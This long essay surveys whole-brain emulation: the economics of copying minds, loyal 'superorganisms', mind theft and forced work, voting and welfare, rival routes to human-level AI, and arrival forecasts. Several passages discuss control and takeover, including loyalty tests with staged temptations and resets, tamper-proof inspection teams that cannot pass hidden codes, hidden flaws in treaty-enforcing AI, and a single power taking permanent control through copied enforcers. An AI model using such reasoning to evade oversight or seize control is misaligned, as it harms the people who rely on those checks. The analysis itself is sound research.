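If copies accept deletion, an employer can start each short task with a copy of a rested emulation and delete that copy afterwards. For a longer job, one copy of a lawyer could read all the documents, and the employer could then save a snapshot of her and run forty copies from it to draft one clause each. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

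Experiments on copies could bring larger gains because the improvements accumulate. A company could teach the same subject to thousands of copies in different ways, keep the copy that learned best as the starting point for the next round, and delete the others. Since all the copies start identical, any difference in their results must come from the teaching or from chance. The company could also alter the copies' software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. Some improvements would work only on copies of the brain in which the company found them, so one lineage's lead could keep growing.

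Employers could screen for trustworthiness in the same way. They could put copies through psychological tests and staged temptations, examine the running software, and save a version that passed. Every copy of that version would begin with the same loyalties. Experience might later change those loyalties, so employers would delete each copy after a short time and start a fresh one.

Few people would accept these terms today, but a few are enough, because each can be copied many times. Shulman describes several reasons why someone might agree. A person who thinks that survival means the continuation of memories and character might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting last night's party. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies carried on her life's projects.

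### Dictatorship or enforceable treaties

A government could copy one thoroughly tested official billions of times to staff its army, police and civil service. Shulman points out that there could be one copy for each of the other residents. The copies might protect a liberal constitution or maintain a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. He therefore thinks superorganisms would make it easier for a single power with objectionable values to take permanent control of the world.

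Human values could also disappear without a takeover. If altering emulations raised their output but risked insanity or a change of values, groups of emulations that refused the alteration might no longer earn enough to keep running. After many such alterations, the surviving emulations might care about nothing that people now value.

The same loyal copies could help prevent this, because rival states could use them to enforce agreements. Shulman's inspection teams would include copies from each state's superorganism, running inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Any member could raise the alarm. Messages to the outside would be public and too short to contain a hidden code. The team would regularly return to an earlier saved version, so its members could not remember military secrets from an inspection. States with such teams could agree to limit dangerous experiments,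 and a large enough coalition could amount to a world government.

Both sides would have to trust the program. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) consider a similar "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement, and warn that one party might hide a flaw in it. They suggest that the less skilled party should build the bot and the more skilled party should inspect it. This fails if the less skilled party cannot build a capable enough bot.

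Shulman recommends choosing and testing the first emulations for benevolence, because any later superorganisms would inherit their character. He does not expect good values to prevail automatically.

### Hanson's objections

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that groups can gain from coordination without sharing values. Property rights and trade were enough to organise farmers, who have long faced starvation if they used their land badly. Similarly, an emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from other people's copies, and extending those rights to dealings within a family of copies would require little more.

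He also thinks shared values have serious drawbacks. As parts of a large organisation adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too. Sending every copy back to one saved state would prevent this, but would also discard what the copies had learned. A single version that is fairly good at many tasks may be much worse at each than a specialist. Evolution has already fitted human minds for loyal teamwork, so making them even more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility. He notes that species and human organisations share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. He concedes that copies of one highly trained worker would find it easier to cooperate, but expects this to make organisations only somewhat larger.

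These objections do not undermine Shulman's claim that deletable workers are cheaper, and Hanson relies on it himself when he predicts that short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, will do most of the work. But a spur can agree to end after an hour without being devoted to its clan, so the market may select for people who keep difficult agreements rather than for members of a superorganism. Whoever controls the computer could easily enforce the agreement by stopping the program, even if the spur has changed its mind.

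The claim that resets keep values stable holds only for some kinds of work. A guard can start every day from the same snapshot, but a lawyer who spends three years on a case has to remember the earlier work. Nobody knows how to merge what separate copies have learned without losing much of it. A group of only fresh copies would therefore be good at routine tasks but poor at work that depends on long experience.

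Hanson's case is weakest for armies and police. Contracts need someone to enforce them, and Shulman warns that the enforcers could all be copies of one mind. Large organisations have struggled to share values partly because every recruit arrives with a different mind. Copying removes that difficulty, so history offers limited reassurance. Shulman has not shown that superorganisms would take over the whole economy, but he has identified a serious risk wherever force matters more than contracts.

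### Two copies of a selfish person

Copies with the same memories can have different interests. Suppose a selfish lawyer copies herself and divides her savings, so that the two, A and B, each start with $500,000. A year later, A has $1 million and B has $20,000. B finds an investment that would turn $100,000 of A's money into $200,000, but B would keep the proceeds, so A would lose $100,000 by funding it.

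| | A's wealth | B's wealth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | $510,000 |
| A pays | $900,000 | $220,000 | $560,000 |

Before the copying, the lawyer did not know which copy would be richer. If she cared equally about both futures, she would have wanted the richer copy to pay. But A now knows she is the richer one, and paying would cost her $100,000. She refuses because she is as selfish as the original.

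A comment on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* describes the same reversal. Before splitting, an egoist would want either copy to give the other two units of pleasure rather than take one for itself. After the split, the copy that faces the choice takes the one unit. Both copies want good things for "me", but the word refers to a different person in each. Bostrom and Shulman allow for this when they write that copying yields identically motivated agents if the goals are "non-indexical", meaning that they do not refer to the agent who holds them, such as a patriot's wish for a particular country to win. A miser's wish for his own bank account to grow does refer to him, so two copies of him would want different accounts to grow.

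Studies of twins offer some indirect evidence. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. They predicted that closer genetic relatives would cooperate more, and the results supported an association between twin type and how often and how continuously pairs cooperated. Copies would resemble each other far more than identical twins do, but twins have usually grown up together, while A and B may have hardly spoken since they separated.

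Hanson's solution is for the original lawyer to sign a contract before copying that makes the richer copy share her gains, but this needs a court to enforce it. Shulman suggests that she could instead change her own motives so that her copies care equally about each other, which is best for her if she cares equally about both. This needs a reliable way of changing motives, and she would have to use it before copying, because a year later A would have no selfish reason to accept the treatment.

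Copies that last an hour pose less of a problem, because they have no time to acquire separate fortunes, though a selfish copy might still want to go on running. Shulman's superorganisms are therefore most plausible when their members are short-lived or when the original cared deeply about something other than herself. If a typical ambitious professional were copied and the copies lived separately, they would become rivals who understood one another unusually well.

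### Multiplying one person's power

A dictator needs thousands of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order or join a plot. Using copies of one loyal guard instead would remove much of this check on the dictator's power. At 100 chips per emulation, 10,000 guards would need a million chips, or 2.5% of the 40 million forecast worldwide for the end of 2026. At today's estimate of 20,000 chips each, they would need five times that forecast supply. Universal surveillance would take longer to become feasible, because one watcher for each resident of a country of ten million would need a billion chips even at 100 each.

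The head of a company could fill its senior posts with copies of herself. Hanson expects nepotism within clans of copies to be a worse problem than family nepotism is now, and thinks emulations would need strong policies to suppress it. He also expects strong central rulers to be more practical than today, because a ruler could run faster than everyone else and put short-lived copies in positions of trust.

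Ordinary law might not restrain a determined clan. Threatening to punish an individual has little effect if that individual is willing to die for the group. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties might have to target the group's goals or the people who created it. They add that a group spread across several countries could withstand action by any one country. To prevent coups, they would allow AI armies and police only if several parts of society controlled them jointly.

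A lie that deceives one copy is likely to deceive the rest. An attacker who obtained one copy could therefore try thousands of lies and threats on it, restoring it from a saved snapshot after each failure, and then use whatever worked on the other copies.

### Stealing a mind

A thief who copies a stored mind leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The thief gains a skilled worker without paying for the scan or the training. Copying would take days over a single fast link, long enough for a careful owner to detect it. The thief would also need hardware to run the copy, which makes theft less attractive while an emulation needs thousands of chips.

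Once emulations were cheap to run, stealing a copy of one could ruin its clan. The clan's members might live on what they charge above their running cost, and pirated copies would drive their price down to that cost. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that much of a state's wealth might consist of such minds, so one act of piracy could destroy that wealth. They compare the crime to kidnapping and human trafficking. Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft because it could lead to torture and slavery and expose their secrets.

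An attacker would have more to gain from conquering a country whose workers were emulations. Killing a country's human workers destroys much of what makes the country worth conquering, but an attacker could replace emulations with copies of its own and take over the computers and robots undamaged.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that publishing research methods would make emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but might make it more dangerous if deep security flaws are unavoidable. They tentatively favour openness.

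Governments would probably also want to check private computers for stolen or mistreated minds. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that would have full access to a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then erase its memory of the search. People could verify the inspector's published code, but they would also have to verify that the government was running that code.

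### Forced work and engineered consent

Caplan predicts that emulations would begin as slaves, partly because copying would help their owners. Slave owners have often not known how much a worker could do. Caplan (2016) argues that an owner of emulations could choose a docile person, make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and then threaten every later copy with pain if it fell short of what they achieved. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he regards this as a great outcome for humans that would hurt nobody.

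Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubted that owners would know so much. For workers running at 1,000 times human speed, an owner's daily check would come about once every three years. The owner could hire fast emulations as overseers, but McCluskey expected them to sympathise with the workers.

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviews the economics of slavery to support his doubts about threats of pain. Owners usually gave slaves some freedom and a share of the income when a job needed judgement, and he expects most work for emulations to need it too. He estimates that slaves made up about 10% of the Roman Empire's population and make up about 0.3% of the world's population today. He also argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so people would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment.

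That bargain would protect a volunteer only while everyone who held a copy kept to it, and someone who stole a copy would not. Hanson notes that if slavery were legal, copies of a single productive slave could fill every slave job in the economy. Historical rates of slavery are therefore a poor guide to how many emulations might suffer.

Requiring consent would not be enough to protect copied minds. Bostrom and Shulman think that no AI capable of informed consent should work without giving it, but they warn that one unusually compliant person could agree to terrible terms and be copied into an enormous underclass. They would also avoid creating a mind that would probably be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

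### Deletion and faulty early versions

Deletion might harm an emulation even if it caused no pain. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a copy can have an adult's mind and the potential for a long life, yet exist only as long as its task lasts. If dying young is a serious loss for a human, it may be one for the copy too.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest storing the most advanced AI systems when they end, so that someone could revive them later, and consider spending about 0.1% of running costs on this. For an emulation that costs $40,000 an hour to run, a copy that lasts an hour would get $40, far too little to store its 3 petabytes. But they also suggest storing only what is needed to reconstruct the final state. For a spur, this could be one snapshot shared with its whole clan, plus a record of the spur's inputs and any random numbers the program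 used.

The first emulations might suffer because they did not work properly. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, whom a company builds by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is barely coherent. After the equivalent of several million years of trial and error, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. Once she can think clearly, the company deceives her about where she is, tempts her to rebel, and erases her memories whenever she makes the wrong choice. It removes unwanted thoughts by repeatedly linking them to stress or fear.

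Emma is a thought experiment, not a forecast. The stage that makes her safe for limited use fits ten million years of experience into just under two calendar years, which would require about a million emulations running in parallel at five times human speed. The same moral problem would arise with fewer faulty versions. Gizmodo quotes a warning that the first conscious machines might be aware of their own defects and have no representative on any ethics committee. Researchers will probably face this problem first with animal emulations. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) describes their moral status as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy.

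Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating minds like Emma's until they have solved such problems. As a safeguard, Shulman wants to make early emulations trustworthy by putting them in staged situations and repeatedly resetting them, but Bradley and Saad say it would be gravely wrong to do either to a person. Informed volunteers could agree to some tests in advance, but a loyalty test works badly if the subject knows when it is happening.

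### Votes and welfare payments

If emulations had the same rights as humans, copying would undermine institutions that rely on slow population growth. Suppose running an emulation takes 100 chips that cost $2 an hour each, and a candidate's supporter creates a million copies that exist for five minutes, just long enough to vote. The votes would cost about $17 each, or about $17 million in total. Spread over a twelve-hour election day, the copies would need only about 700,000 chips. Even without fraud, long-lived digital minds could become a large majority and vote to change the property laws on which humans depend.

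Welfare payments would face a similar problem. A country that pays ten million people $1,000 a month spends $10 billion a month. If 90 million digital minds join and the budget stays the same, everyone gets $100 a month, which might support a cheap digital mind but not a human. Distributing the money according to need might not help humans either. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of energy that could sustain one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. None of this applies to the first emulations, since running one for a year at $40,000 an hour would cost about $350 million.

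Shulman and Bostrom ask what rules people would accept if humans could reproduce as quickly. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely impose limits. They suggest several:

- Parents could post a bond large enough to support their offspring before creating them.
- Governments could issue a limited number of permits to reproduce.
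- Someone who made copies could have to share one vote with them.

Making a mind's copies share one vote removes the incentive to create copies for an election, because a thousand copies would have a thousandth of a vote each. But sharing becomes harder to defend as the copies diverge. After thirty years with different jobs and families, they would be a thousand different people with one vote between them. A waiting period before a new copy could vote would stop people from making copies just before an election, but someone rich enough could keep a million copies running until they qualified. Hanson also thinks one vote per emulation would work badly, and considers weighting votes by how fast each emulation runs. That would require intrusive monitoring and give more votes to whoever could afford more hardware.

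Shulman and Bostrom test such rules against two principles. If two beings have the same abilities and conscious experience, neither what they are made of nor how they came into existence should affect their moral status. A limit on rapid copying can satisfy these principles if it would apply equally to humans who could copy themselves, but a law that denied emulations the vote because they run on chips would violate them. Some digital minds may differ from humans enough to justify different treatment, but Shulman and Bostrom note that emulations do not.

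They also propose a compromise over resources. Digital minds might get far more well-being from each unit of resources than humans can, so someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would give them everything. Giving digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01% would be almost as good by that standard. It could also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, if digital minds made the world enormously richer. For humans to keep even their present total on a 0.01% share, the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold. That would take 13.3 doublings, or about 20 years if the economy doubled every 18 months.

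The agreement would be hard to maintain once humans are a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. They recognise that designing minds to consent may be wrong in itself, but argue that a programmer has to give a new AI some preferences and may as well choose good ones. This argument is weaker for emulations, which already have the preferences of the person scanned. Developers could select volunteers who respect other people's rights, but if Shulman is right about competition, copies of those volunteers would also have to stay productive enough that less scrupulous copies didn't displace them.

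## Emulation compared with other routes to human-level minds

The effects on wages and power described above don't require emulation, and would follow from whichever kind of human-level software arrives first.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered five routes: artificial intelligence, whole-brain emulation, biological enhancement of human brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide to the book, the technologies for emulation appeared attainable by very roughly the middle of this century. Many AI researchers gave emulation little weight. In a survey cited by the guide, which asked what approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, 46% of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence included emulation, but none of the respondents from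 the 100 most cited authors in AI did.

AI developers now set up a training process that finds a model's weights, rather than developing intelligent algorithms "by hand" as the guide describes. They often don't know in detail how the finished model works. Emulation originally appealed because it would produce intelligence without a theory of intelligence. Training also does this, and it doesn't need a theory of brain cells either, so much of that appeal is gone. AI is also far better funded. The 2026 memo that supplied the earlier estimate of running costs puts AI investment at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and spending on emulation at probably the low tens of millions.

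| Route | What people must understand first | Data needed | Copying and improvement | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained AI | How to train large networks | Text, tasks and feedback | Easy to copy and retrain | Gradual |
| Brain-inspired AI | A few useful principles of the brain | As for trained AI, plus findings from neuroscience | Easy on digital chips | Gradual, with possible jumps |
| Imitation from recordings | How to train large networks | Recordings of a person's behaviour or brain activity | Easy to copy, but only as good as the recordings | Gradual |
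| Emulation | How every type of brain cell works and changes | A full scan and many experiments on cells | Easy to copy, hard to improve | Mostly at the end |
| Biological enhancement | Which genes or drugs affect ability | Genetic data and test results from many people | Nobody can copy what the person learns | Slow |
| Brain-computer interfaces | How to read and write neural signals | Recordings from implants | Each user needs an implant | Gradual |

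Better organisations can make a group of people more capable, but they don't create a new mind, so the table leaves them out.

### Trained AI at the end of 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

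The models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train a model to write code that passes a test, because a computer can check each attempt, but they have no such check for choosing a promising research question.

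The exact horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the method. But a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If so, the recent gains are more impressive than the earlier ones.

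Models can also do less in a real workplace than their success on METR's tasks suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside two AI companies. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Workplace tasks often have unclear goals and depend on unwritten knowledge.

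Even so, trained AI already helps to build its successors. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

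Trained AI does not yet match people at everything, but it is already useful. A model that can draft half of a law firm's routine contracts earns money that helps pay for the next model, whereas an emulation of a lawyer with half of its plasticity rules wrong might not be able to draft any. A comment in the *Superintelligence* study guide suggests that emulation could bring an unusually abrupt jump in ability, because engineers would be "stealing" a finished technology from nature instead of designing it step by step.

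### Brain-inspired AI as a rival

An emulation has to reproduce everything in the brain that affects behaviour, whether or not anyone knows what it is for, while brain-inspired AI needs only the parts that turn out to be useful. If neuroscientists worked out how a fly learns from a single bad experience, AI developers could try the same learning rule in an artificial network within weeks. An emulation project would still need the rules for every other kind of synapse, as well as a scan of a human brain. Much of the research that leads towards emulation could therefore help brain-inspired AI first.

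Emulation research may help AI only a little. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on it would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. But that is an average over many possible discoveries. A method that let AI learn from one example as well as people do would help AI far more, since it would remove a major weakness of trained AI.

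Some engineers are trying to copy the brain's hardware instead of its learning rules. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which collects expert forecasts, describes current knowledge of how to build such systems as very limited. If such a system relied on the quirks of analogue components to save power, it would also be a mortal computer in Hinton's sense, and nobody could copy what it had learned.

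According to the study guide, an AI built from only a few insights about the brain might also be very unlike a human, in which case it would lack emulation's main distinguishing feature, its likeness to a person.

### Enhancing or connecting living brains

Biological enhancement could mean selecting embryos, editing genes or giving people drugs. Researchers would need to know that a gene affects reasoning, but not how. Embryo selection and gene editing would take decades to produce skilled adults, since a child born from a selected embryo in 2027 would finish her education in about 2050. AI developers could release dozens of generations of models in that time. Drugs work sooner, but none can turn an average lawyer into an outstanding one.

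A brain-computer interface records or stimulates neurons, usually through implanted electrodes. A researcher quoted in UCSF Magazine says their team can now track hundreds of individual neurons in a person's brain during surgery, which the team had not thought possible ten years earlier. This is still fewer than one in 80 million of the brain's neurons.

More electrodes would not necessarily make the user much more intelligent. If an implant could send a whole contract to a lawyer's brain in a millisecond, she would still have to think about each clause at the speed of her own neurons. If a computer did the thinking and sent her only the conclusion, the computer would be the powerful mind and the implant a convenient way to consult it. Sotala and Valpola's exocortex, which gradually becomes part of the user's own mind, might avoid this objection, but it would need far better implants. Both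 biological enhancement and implants leave most of what a person knows in living tissue, where nobody can copy it.

### Stanford's digital twin

On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

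The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced. The team records their brain activity with two machines in turn, a powerful MRI scanner that locates it to within about a millimetre and wearable magnetic sensors that time it to within about a millisecond. The team will then test the model on conditions absent from the training data and on other laboratories' data, and compare it with simpler models.

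This is a project to imitate brains from recordings, and the arithmetic shows how far that is from emulation. The plan allows about 140 hours, or 504,000 seconds, for each person. Even if the scanner recorded every cubic millimetre of a 1,200-cubic-centimetre brain once a second for that whole time, it would produce

1.2 × 10^6 × 504,000 ≈ 6 × 10^11 measurements,

or about one for every 280 synapses. Each measurement would also be an average. The cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers mapped contained 150 million synapses, and the scanner would give a single number for all of them.

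To get round this, the institute proposes the super-resolution hypothesis, which is that a model that has to match the MRI data, the magnetic data and the person's behaviour at once might describe brain activity in finer detail than any of the recordings. This could work for features that most brains share. If only one pattern of activity in the visual cortex fits all three kinds of data, the model may find it. The method is much less likely to work for what one person has learned. Two lawyers may remember different things about the same client because their synapses differ within the same cubic millimetre of brain tissue. If no experiment brings those memories to mind, the model will not be able to recover them from the recordings.

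Predicting responses to new scenes would be an achievement, but the model could do that without working as the brain does. To show that it was an emulation, the team would have to test it on memories that the experiments had not covered, or use it to predict how a volunteer's brain would change after a month of learning Spanish. The institute does not claim that the model will pass such tests. Its stated aims are to advance brain research and, in the longer term, help treat brain disorders.

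Similar models already exist. In March 2026, Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* presented a model that predicts how human brains respond to complex stimuli. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* discusses Stanford researcher Andreas Tolias's digital twin of the mouse visual cortex. The twin is part of the project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, so researchers can compare a model of the cortex's activity with its actual wiring, which they can't do with living volunteers.

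As a route to capable minds, imitating a person amounts to training an AI on unusual data. A developer who wanted to imitate a contract lawyer would probably learn more from twenty years of her drafts and emails than from 140 hours of brain scans. The scans might add things her writing leaves out, such as what she noticed but decided not to mention.

### When a human emulation might arrive

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) used a statistical model to estimate when brain emulation would arrive. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed neuroscientists instead. Schons, a lead writer of the 2025 report on brain emulation, gave a personal forecast in the essay *Building Brains on a Computer*. The 2026 memo examined whether emulation could arrive before AI that matches people at most work.

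| Source | Method | Forecast for a human | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | 100,000 random scenarios | 50% by 2064, if it ever arrives | The inputs are guesses |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Survey of 312 neuroscientists | 50% by 2125 | Few of those invited replied |
| Schons | Judgement after a long review | Probably within a few decades | One person's view, and perhaps of a frozen emulation |
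| The 2026 memo | Rough cost estimates and judgement | After human-level AI, then probably more than a year | Depends on guesses about future AI |

Sandberg's model picks a date for each of three requirements and takes the latest:

arrival = max(hardware, scanning, neuroscience).

For hardware, each scenario uses a randomly chosen level of detail for the emulation, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for the future price of computing. For scanning and neuroscience, serious work starts at a random time within 30 years. Scanning then takes about 10 years, give or take 10, and the spread for neuroscience is three times as wide. Half of the successful scenarios produce an emulation between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% do so before 2040.

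Sandberg describes these inputs as "the author's own guesses", and the results depend heavily on them. Using an older set of computing prices moves the median from 2064 to 2059. Assuming steady exponential progress, instead of a curve that speeds up and then levels off, moves it to 2115. The median also excludes failures. In 20% of scenarios computers never become good enough, so only about 40% of all scenarios have produced an emulation by 2064. With the older prices, 51% of scenarios fail, so only about 25% have produced one by 2059. Sandberg warns against treating these failure rates as serious estimates.

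The estimate of a 50% chance by 2064 almost certainly comes from Sandberg's 2014 model, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. The first versions of Sandberg's paper used the older computing prices and so gave a median of 2059. The median became 2064 only when he changed the data for version 1.2, six years after the roadmap.

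The model's hardware assumptions are also out of date. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of successful scenarios, but at $40,000 an hour, $1 billion would already rent enough chips to run one five-compartment emulation for nearly three years. If that level of detail is enough, neuroscience and scanning are now the obstacles. Sandberg points out that which requirement is met last affects how much warning people would get. If it is hardware, researchers will emulate small animals for years while they wait for bigger computers, whereas a final breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, in a field that most people had dismissed. Scanning a human brain would still need thousands of microscopes, though, which would be hard to overlook.

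Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human.

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Only 12% of the memory specialists contacted for the survey and 7% of the other neuroscientists replied. The invitation did not mention emulation, so enthusiasts are less likely to have dominated the sample. The date of 2125 is less precise than it looks, because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Neuroscientists are also not experts on how much AI will speed up research.

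The respondents were more optimistic about whether emulation is possible than about when it will happen. The median respondent saw a 40% chance that an animal's well-preserved brain, combined with general data on its species, contains enough information to emulate its long-term memory. The median estimate rose to 62% if recordings from the same animal's brain cells were also available. This suggests that better implants could help emulation even if they do little to raise intelligence directly.

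Schons's forecast is the most optimistic of the four, but the memo's author takes it to mean a frozen emulation of a generic brain, which would be little use as a worker. The author expects AI that matches people at most work within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. He or she worked out many of the figures with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and calls them rough.

Expert forecasts had AI arriving before emulation even when Bostrom was writing. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a median of 2040 for machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, 24 years before Sandberg's median for emulation. A more recent survey cited by Sarma and colleagues used a stricter definition and gave 2047, while prediction markets pointed to the 2030s. Different groups answered different questions, so the exact gap means little,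 but all the forecasts put AI first. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* gave similar reasons for doubting that emulations will come soon: the limits of scanning and computing, and past projects that missed ambitious goals, such as part of Europe's Human Brain Project.

### Whether AI could then build an emulation

If trained AI arrives first, it could make emulation come much sooner than neuroscientists estimated in a survey. It could do nearly all the proofreading that a human connectome requires. It could also design experiments, write the software and look for plasticity rules in the results. Some steps would still take months because they depend on chemistry, living cells and machines that someone has to build.

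| Step | What sets the pace | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on plasticity | Cultured neurons have to mature | 1–3 months per batch |
| Trials on whole mouse brains | Each trial has to finish before the next can correct its mistakes | About 2 months each, on optimistic assumptions |
| Preparing the human tissue | Gels have to set and swell, and stains have to soak in | At least several weeks |
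| Imaging the human brain | The number of microscopes | A year with 16,000, or 3 months with 64,000 |
| Checking long-term behaviour | Animals learn and age at their own speed | Months or years |

One three-month batch of neurons, two mouse trials and a three-month scan would take ten months in total, or about eleven with the chemistry. The memo gives a minimum of roughly six months, if almost everything works the first time and someone spends about $10 billion, but describes more than a year as more realistic. A careful project might also test its methods on monkeys before scanning a human volunteer, which would take longer.

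The microscopes are a bigger obstacle than the laboratory space. Factories make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so making 16,000 would take decades at the current rate, and no existing model is both fast and sharp enough. The memo also overstates the volume of the swollen tissue. A cubic millimetre that expands 16-fold in each direction fills 4 millilitres, not the 4 litres the memo allows for each block. The 6,500 blocks in preparation at any time would therefore contain about 27 litres of gel, not 27 cubic metres.

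AI could replace some experiments with molecular simulations of synapses. With current methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, though better algorithms could reduce this. Simulation would avoid the wait for cells to grow, but researchers would still need real neurons to check the results.

Testing whether an emulation develops normally may be the hardest part to speed up. An emulation running at five times normal speed could live through a year in about ten weeks. To check whether it had changed as a living animal would, researchers would need to compare it with animals that had lived for a year. They could start observing those animals early, but would have to know in advance what to measure.

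A much more intelligent AI might invent a better scanning method. The memo argues that even this method probably couldn't leave the brain alive, because it would have to extract petabytes of detail from deep inside living tissue without damaging it. That argument is reasonable for known techniques, but it doesn't rule out unknown ones.

Preparing now would save little of this time. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI arrives would bring the first emulation forward by about a week, because the AI would quickly redo or surpass most of the earlier work. This is the memo's least certain figure, and it could be far too low if the money paid for slow work that AI could not speed up, such as observing ageing mice for years.

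By the time such a project succeeded, the AI that made it possible could probably do a contract lawyer's work at a small fraction of an emulation's cost. Emulation would then appeal mainly to people who wanted a particular person's mind, for example because they hoped to go on living as software or trusted that person's judgement more than an AI's.

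## Whether emulations would be safer than trained AI

An emulation of a decent person would start with that person's values, whereas AI developers have to train good values into a system and then find out whether this worked. Some researchers have therefore hoped that emulations would come first and help people develop stronger AI safely. Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011) that the vast majority of participants in an informal workshop poll in 2009 thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) safer. But a workshop two years later advised against speeding up emulation research, according to *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of its findings. The two answers are compatible, because emulations could be safer than trained AI even if most attempts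 to build one ended up helping AI developers.

### The case for emulating people first

Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presents joint work with Carl Shulman, describes emulations as a "relatively known quantity". Psychologists already know a good deal about how people respond to temptation, threats and rewards. A project could use that knowledge to choose its volunteers and design rules for them years before the technology was ready. Developers of a new kind of AI can't study its character until they have trained it.

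The choice of volunteers matters because every copy would inherit their values. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, expects the first emulations to be more ethical than the average person. He reasons that more people would want to upload someone much better than themselves than someone much worse, especially while the public was still debating who should be uploaded first.

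A project could emulate researchers it trusts and set the emulations to work on AI safety. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue about such a plan, presents running the emulated researchers faster as a third option, besides slowing AI down and making safety researchers more productive.

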